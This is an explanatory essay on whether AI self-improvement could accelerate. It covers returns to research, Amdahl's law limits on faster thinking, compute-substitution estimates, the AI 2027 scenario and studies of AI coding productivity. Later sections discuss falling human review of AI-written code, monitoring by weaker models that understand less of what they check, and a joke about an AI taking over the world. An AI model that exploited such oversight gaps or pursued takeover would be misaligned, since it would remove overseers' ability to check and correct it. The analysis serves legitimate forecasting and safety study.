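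Ord agrees that evidence from one stretch of growth can't show what happens later, because the conditions for an asymptote depend on the whole course of growth. This weakens Thorstad's use of past trends as well as Chalmers's use of Turing. An exponent measured below 1 today may rise above 1 later, and the reverse is also possible.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers have nevertheless tried to measure how strong the returns are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of past progress in software and AI found diminishing returns (Erdil and colleagues, 2024; Eth and Davidson, 2025), so growth would slow if research effort stayed fixed. These findings agree with the evidence from chips and farming, but they don't show what would happen if better AI added to the research effort.

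To find out, Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which the growth rate of AI capability rises even though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This doesn't require capability to approach infinity. In their simplest calculation, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

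The return to research, λ/β in the notation above, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. We can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency roughly triples each year. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.

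They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and a 2.7-fold improvement adds about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

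The real figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

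Suppose a company doubles its research effort. With a return of 1, its algorithms eventually become twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which adds 4.5 points of capability. At 9% per point, this raises research effort by a further 47%, which eventually raises efficiency by another 47%. Each later round adds less, and together the rounds make the algorithms nearly five times as efficient. The feedback more than doubles the effect of the original investment, but it dies out. At the threshold, each round would add as much as the one before, and the gains would never end.

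As an average for the period, 9% is more likely to be too high than too low. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering doesn't speed up every part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. The survey at Anthropic also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the gain per point may have risen over the 16 points. If the early points added almost nothing, the latest ones may have added more than 15% each.

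The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated from the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
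| Initial training, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Initial training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All methods, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% per point would be enough, but the 2% to 4% from METR's survey would not. The growth of research effort matters just as much. If effort had only doubled each year, the threshold in the middle row would be about 10%. More recently, effort may have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Present data therefore favour a loop that dies out, but not by a wide margin.

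A better estimate would need figures that companies rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research, and they ask the companies to report it. They also suggest experiments that give different teams more researchers, more computing power, or both. An attempt to use market prices to infer how well labour can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

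The calculation leaves out feedback through the economy. More capable AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI. Davidson and colleagues (2026) work out how such loops combine using a matrix, a table of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth accelerates if it is greater than 1. Loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can therefore do so together. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplified version of this condition, the loop through AI research has a strength of about 0.56 at 9% per point, so the economic loops would have to contribute about 0.44 to bring the total to 1. The economic loops would also take longer to have an effect, because someone has to build the chips.

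Other omitted factors make acceleration less likely. Better algorithms seem to help large models more than small ones, so they may stop helping unless training compute keeps growing. AI may also improve only some parts of its own development. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and improving that process further can never make the whole more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause spurts of growth, with pauses until AI can speed up the other part too.

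Even if algorithms improved at an accelerating rate, AI's abilities in other areas might not. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics, and these skills are useful for improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to these skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could lead to breakthroughs in mathematics while AI improved only slowly at work whose results are harder to check.

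## How far faster thinking speeds up progress

How often AI can complete the self-improvement loop depends on how much of the loop's time is spent thinking. If nearly all of it is, minds that think a hundred times as fast as people could complete the loop almost a hundred times as often. If most of the time is spent waiting for chips, experiments or somebody's approval, faster thinking would speed up the loop much less.

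### A thousand years of thinking

Yudkowsky argues that, since human brains have hardly changed, mainly time separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first. By time he means the ability of events to happen one after another. The inventors of the transistor, for example, needed somebody else to have discovered electricity first. On this view, a civilisation of minds no cleverer than ours but a hundred times as fast could make the next thousand years of discoveries in ten years.

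Adding people doesn't have the same effect. Intel could have afforded to double its research staff but didn't, which suggests to Yudkowsky that its most valuable discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. He also thinks science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. In 1999 more than 50,000 people took part in a game of chess against Kasparov over the internet, voting on each move, and he still beat them. (They played much better than any of them could have alone, and Kasparov was reading their online discussions.)

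These examples may understate what many copies of an AI could do together. People have to explain their ideas in words, whereas one AI could copy a skill directly from another. Yudkowsky also thinks adding scientists helps so little in large part because of scientific institutions, which AIs wouldn't have to imitate. If he is right, adding more AIs would help more than adding more people does, and rapid progress would depend less on how fast each AI thinks.

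By 2013 Yudkowsky himself doubted that faster hardware would be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. The serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004, and he expected an AI to gain more from better algorithms or from spreading onto existing machines than from waiting for new chips. He still thought very fast thinking would probably arrive eventually, partly because better algorithms could let each thought take fewer steps.

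### Waiting for the world

A fast mind may still depend on slow instruments. Yudkowsky writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer would probably just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Pure mathematicians are at the other extreme, since they need little except thought. For the fields in between, he suggests looking at whether laboratories close at night, as most do. If a laboratory closes, its instruments can't be the main constraint, because researchers who never slept could get more use out of the same equipment.

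By this test, AI research looks more like astronomy, because developers have good reason to keep their expensive chips busy day and night. But some of those chips may be running badly chosen experiments, and faster thinkers might choose better ones.

Yudkowsky expects people to invest in faster instruments once slow ones are holding everything else back, though he concedes that building them takes longer than rewriting a program. This delay can feel endless to a fast mind and still be very short for everyone else. In a joke about it, an AI that took over the world in four days complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its custom-made proteins, which implies a mind running about 1.8 million times as fast as a person.

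This example assumes that the proteins quickly lead to something powerful. Yudkowsky argued that if predicting the structure of proteins turned out to be a purely intellectual problem, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold also learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it didn't solve the problem by thought alone. A superintelligence might still do far more with the same predictions than people have.

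### The share that cannot speed up

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, of which they spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If they thought 100 times as fast, the thinking would take 0.8 days and the whole project 20.8, so they would finish 4.8 times sooner. Even infinitely fast thinkers would need 20 days, which limits the gain to a factor of five. In general, if a share *s* of the work can't speed up and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

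1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel.

| Share that can't speed up | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |

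With a fixed share of 20%, the fast civilisation would need 208 years instead of ten to make the next thousand years of discoveries. However fast it thought, it would need at least 200. That would still be almost five times the historical pace, an enormous change, but the civilisation would not get centuries ahead within a few years.

Faster minds might reorganise the work so that it needed fewer experiments, but this would save much time only if extra thought could replace most of them. At 100 times human speed, they could think ten times as long about each experiment and finish the thinking in 8 days instead of 80. If the extra thought let them skip half the experiments, the project would take 18 days, not much less than the 20.8 it would take without the extra thought. If they could skip nine in ten, it would take 10 days.

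Delays also matter less when projects can overlap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, considers a fixed lag of a few years between research and its results. The lag would delay the rapid decade without preventing it, because researchers could start new projects while they waited for old ones, as drug companies do with clinical trials. Overlapping projects helps less with self-improvement, where developers often need the result of one step before they can take the next.

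Cleverer minds, unlike faster ones, can shrink the fixed share. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models more efficient AI as doing more research with the same computing power, and more capable AI as taking over tasks that only humans could do before. Efficiency works like a higher *k*, and capability like a lower *s*. As the table shows, capability matters more once thinking is already fast. With a fixed share of 20%, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed adds only about 4% to the overall pace, whereas reducing the share to 5% more than triples it.

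### What holds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold back the improvement of AI: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for running the AI agents that do the research, and for training the final models. Human labour would remain necessary if the agents lacked the "taste" to judge which ideas are worth trying. Cunningham and colleagues also say that shortages of electricity or capital may slow the growth of computing power, and that political decisions could slow the use of AI.

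Some of these are delays, such as a training run that takes months. Others are shortages, which extra thinking can sometimes make up for. A researcher with few chips can plan each experiment more carefully, or run a small one first. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra computing power. If it is above zero but below 1, extra thinking helps up to a limit set by the computing power available. If it is 1 or more, there is no such limit.

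Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted heavily towards computing power.

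In the first model, the elasticity is 2.58, so thinking can easily replace computing power. The second model counts the experiments a company could run near the size of its largest AI models. These experiments became more expensive as AI models grew, and the estimated elasticity is about zero.

The author's own calculation below shows how much depends on this number. It assumes that computing power has a weight of 20% in research, that its supply stays fixed, and that thinking becomes 100 times as fast.

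| Elasticity of substitution | Research goes faster by a factor of | Limit at any thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 40 | None |
| 2.58 | 71 | None |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same results as Amdahl's law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking a weight of 70%, based on the share of research spending that goes to labour. On those assumptions, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises research effort about 25-fold.

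Whitfill and Wu can't say which of their models is right, and they have only 27 yearly observations. They also assume, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. The evidence is therefore compatible with both almost no gain from faster thinking and a very large one.

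### A company with slow researchers

In 2025 Greenblatt and Lifland approached the same question in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* by imagining researchers slower than people. They compared three companies, each with the same total amount of computing to use.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
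| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like today's median | Like today's mix | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock. SlowCorp's staff have only a week, as if they thought 50 times more slowly than NormalCorp's staff.

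Most people would expect SlowCorp to get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. He argues that if having fewer, slower researchers would reduce progress that much, having more, faster ones should increase it by a similar amount. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. By the same reasoning, anyone who expects SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better than NormalCorp.

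Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might differ. They gave AutomatedCorp a 50-fold increase in staff but SlowCorp only a fivefold cut, because large teams duplicate more work than small ones. People also need time to get started, which makes a single week especially short. Finally, a shortage of one input can matter more than a surplus. Wheat needs both land and water, so a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water gets a far smaller harvest, while one with a hundred times as much gains very little.

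Amdahl's law predicts this kind of difference. With a fixed share of 20%, researchers who think 50 times more slowly take about 40 times as long to finish a project, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 50 = 40.2, whereas researchers who think 50 times faster finish only about 4.6 times as fast. Someone can therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would be a modest success.

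Greenblatt and Lifland answer that nothing makes today's researchers special. They imagine aliens who have as much computing power as people but think 50 times more slowly. To those aliens, our researchers would look like AutomatedCorp, and they would be wrong to expect only a small gain from thinking as fast as we do.

This is a good reply to someone who has no idea how large the fixed share is, but the aliens could measure it. In the example above, experiments account for only 0.5% of a project because thinking takes the aliens so long. From that share, they could work out that faster thinking would speed them up by at most 200-fold. Researchers who measured a share of 20% would know that their limit was fivefold. Greenblatt and Lifland agree that real experiments with different amounts of labour could settle the matter.

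Some readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that SlowCorp fails for an irrelevant reason. Companies have adapted their methods to the present balance between researchers and chips, and a normal training run takes longer than SlowCorp's single week. A company that had always had slow staff and abundant chips would have automated much more of its work, so it would do better than SlowCorp. That would make the expected gain for AutomatedCorp smaller.

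Another reader argued that the scarce resource is experiments near the size of the largest models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. Researchers could hardly have invented reasoning models by testing ideas on GPT-2, which wasn't capable enough to show whether the ideas worked. A reply in the same discussion suggests that fast researchers could aim for a smaller model. Training it with a thousandth of the computing power would set them back about four years of algorithmic progress, but they could run many more experiments near the intended size. If their research went 20 times as fast, they would make up the four years in about ten weeks.

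### The speeds in AI 2027

The figures for AutomatedCorp are close to those in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. The scenario puts human thinking speed at ten words a second.

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model in March 2027. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times, but the company's algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. If speed were the only change, Amdahl's law would imply that about 22% of the original working time went to steps that don't get faster. In September, 300,000 copies of a better model think about 50 times as fast as people, and algorithmic progress also speeds up about 50 times.

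Between March and September, thinking speed and the number of copies each rise by less than a factor of two, while the pace of progress rises more than twelvefold. Most of this increase must come from better judgement. The March model is an excellent programmer but still relies on people to decide what to try, whereas the September model is better at AI research than any human. So the scenario gives little support to the idea that speed alone would cause an explosion.

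The speeds have become easier to believe. At Erdil's ratio of 50 tokens to 20 words, 30 times human speed is 750 tokens a second and 50 times is 1,250. OpenAI advertises up to 750 tokens a second for its fastest service, and some small models exceed 1,250. Running hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model at such speeds would be much harder. The forecast's median date for a superhuman programmer also moved back by a year and a half in July 2025.

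The 50-fold gain in September is harder to justify than the thinking speeds. For thinking 50 times as fast to produce that gain by itself, every part of the work would have to speed up 50-fold, but the scenario describes OpenBrain as badly short of computing power for experiments. The extra copies and better judgement would have to make up for the shortage. Overall progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress. In June OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, but overall progress is only about five times as fast, because roughly half of normal progress comes from additional computing power, which is growing at its usual rate.

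*My Takeaways From AI 2027* reports that defenders of the scenario reply that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. Sceptics answer that researchers need chips to find out which new algorithms work. Smarter researchers might need fewer experiments, but then an explosion couldn't begin until AIs were smarter than human researchers. This answer most weakens the argument from speed alone, which assumes minds that are faster than people but no cleverer.

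### What faster programming has achieved

Programming is the part of AI research that AI has sped up most visibly, and several studies have measured what happened to the rest of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting.

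The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because AI may not have caused all of this increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though these methods may mistake some of AI's effect for a general trend.

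The extra code then had to go through review. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

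This supports both sides of the argument about the fixed share. Review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts, and the company then reorganised the work to relieve it. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it didn't limit its developers' spending on AI tools.

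Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of software development using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from ones that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own.

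| Measure of output | After adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at each stage, from a 17-fold increase in lines of code to a 30% increase in releases, the versions developers publish for others to use. If 2.8 times as many commits meant programming took 1/2.8 of the time, Amdahl's law would imply that about 64% of the work behind a release had not sped up. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, a value included in the earlier table. If that figure held throughout AI research, even unlimited thinking speed would help very little.

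But the estimate describes a period in which people still reviewed and released most software, and it could rise as AI takes over those stages. Ordinary software is also an imperfect guide to AI research, because a laboratory can test a training method without waiting for customers. In four app stores, developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps didn't increase, possibly because users take time to discover them.

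Earlier studies found much smaller effects. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The studies measure different things, so the difference between 3.6% and 180% doesn't show how quickly the tools improved.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. The share reviewed by people was typically about eight percentage points lower for these than for other pull requests, though the gap disappears when the count is weighted by contributor. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, apparently contributors who run many agents, the review rate fell from roughly 50%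 in early 2024 to below 30%. Human review is therefore not a fixed share of AI research, since organisations can reduce it if they accept knowing less about their own code.

### Less time to respond

Fast progress is dangerous partly because people need time to notice a problem, agree on what to do and do it. Yudkowsky asks at what stage events will happen too fast for governments, which take weeks or months to react, and for individuals, who take seconds or minutes.

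If a government takes three months to respond, an AI running at 50 times human speed can do 12.5 years of thinking in the meantime. But if experiments and other delays hold overall progress to five times its usual pace, only 15 months' worth of progress happens in those three months. The first figure matters more for threats that consist mostly of thinking and typing, such as breaking into computers, and the second for threats that need new chips or laboratory results.

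Checking an AI's work can take longer than the work itself. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff need several days to check what one of its models does in a day. If they need three days, after a month they have checked ten days of its work and have two months of checking left. OpenBrain uses an older model to keep the checking manageable, but the older model understands less and less of what it checks.

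People may get a warning if dangerous abilities first appear in slow systems. If a system takes four years to go from 100 times slower than a person to 100 times faster, as in the earlier example, anyone who tests it in the first two years can see what it does while it is still slower than a person.

Yudkowsky doubts that a slow start would guarantee enough time. He argues, though he is uncertain, that a slow AI that already uses a huge amount of hardware probably has inefficient algorithms, so improving them would bring larger gains. People might also misread the warning. A system that takes a week to break into a computer may not seem alarming, but at 100 times the speed it would need less than two hours. The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it, which is unlikely if a company keeps its best systems to itself, as OpenBrain does for months.

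Defenders can use fast systems too. A software company can search its own code for weaknesses before attackers do, often with better access and more computing power. This is the best reason to think speed won't always favour the attacker, and it is strongest when defenders get the new system first.

Attackers and defenders with equally fast systems may still gain different amounts, because different shares of their work can't speed up. Suppose that share is 1% for an attacker and 20% for a defender, because engineers have to test each repair and customers have to install it. With systems running at 100 times human speed, the attacker would work about 50 times as fast as before, and the defender about 4.8 times as fast. Defenders can narrow this gap in advance by making systems harder to attack, installing repairs automatically and letting software isolate suspicious machines without human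 approval.

Automatic responses also remove the human check that would otherwise catch mistakes. If a hospital lets an AI disconnect its computers within a second of a suspected attack, the AI will sometimes disconnect them when there is no attack. Developers could instead run their own systems more slowly to give people time to follow the work, but they would fall behind any competitor that didn't slow down.
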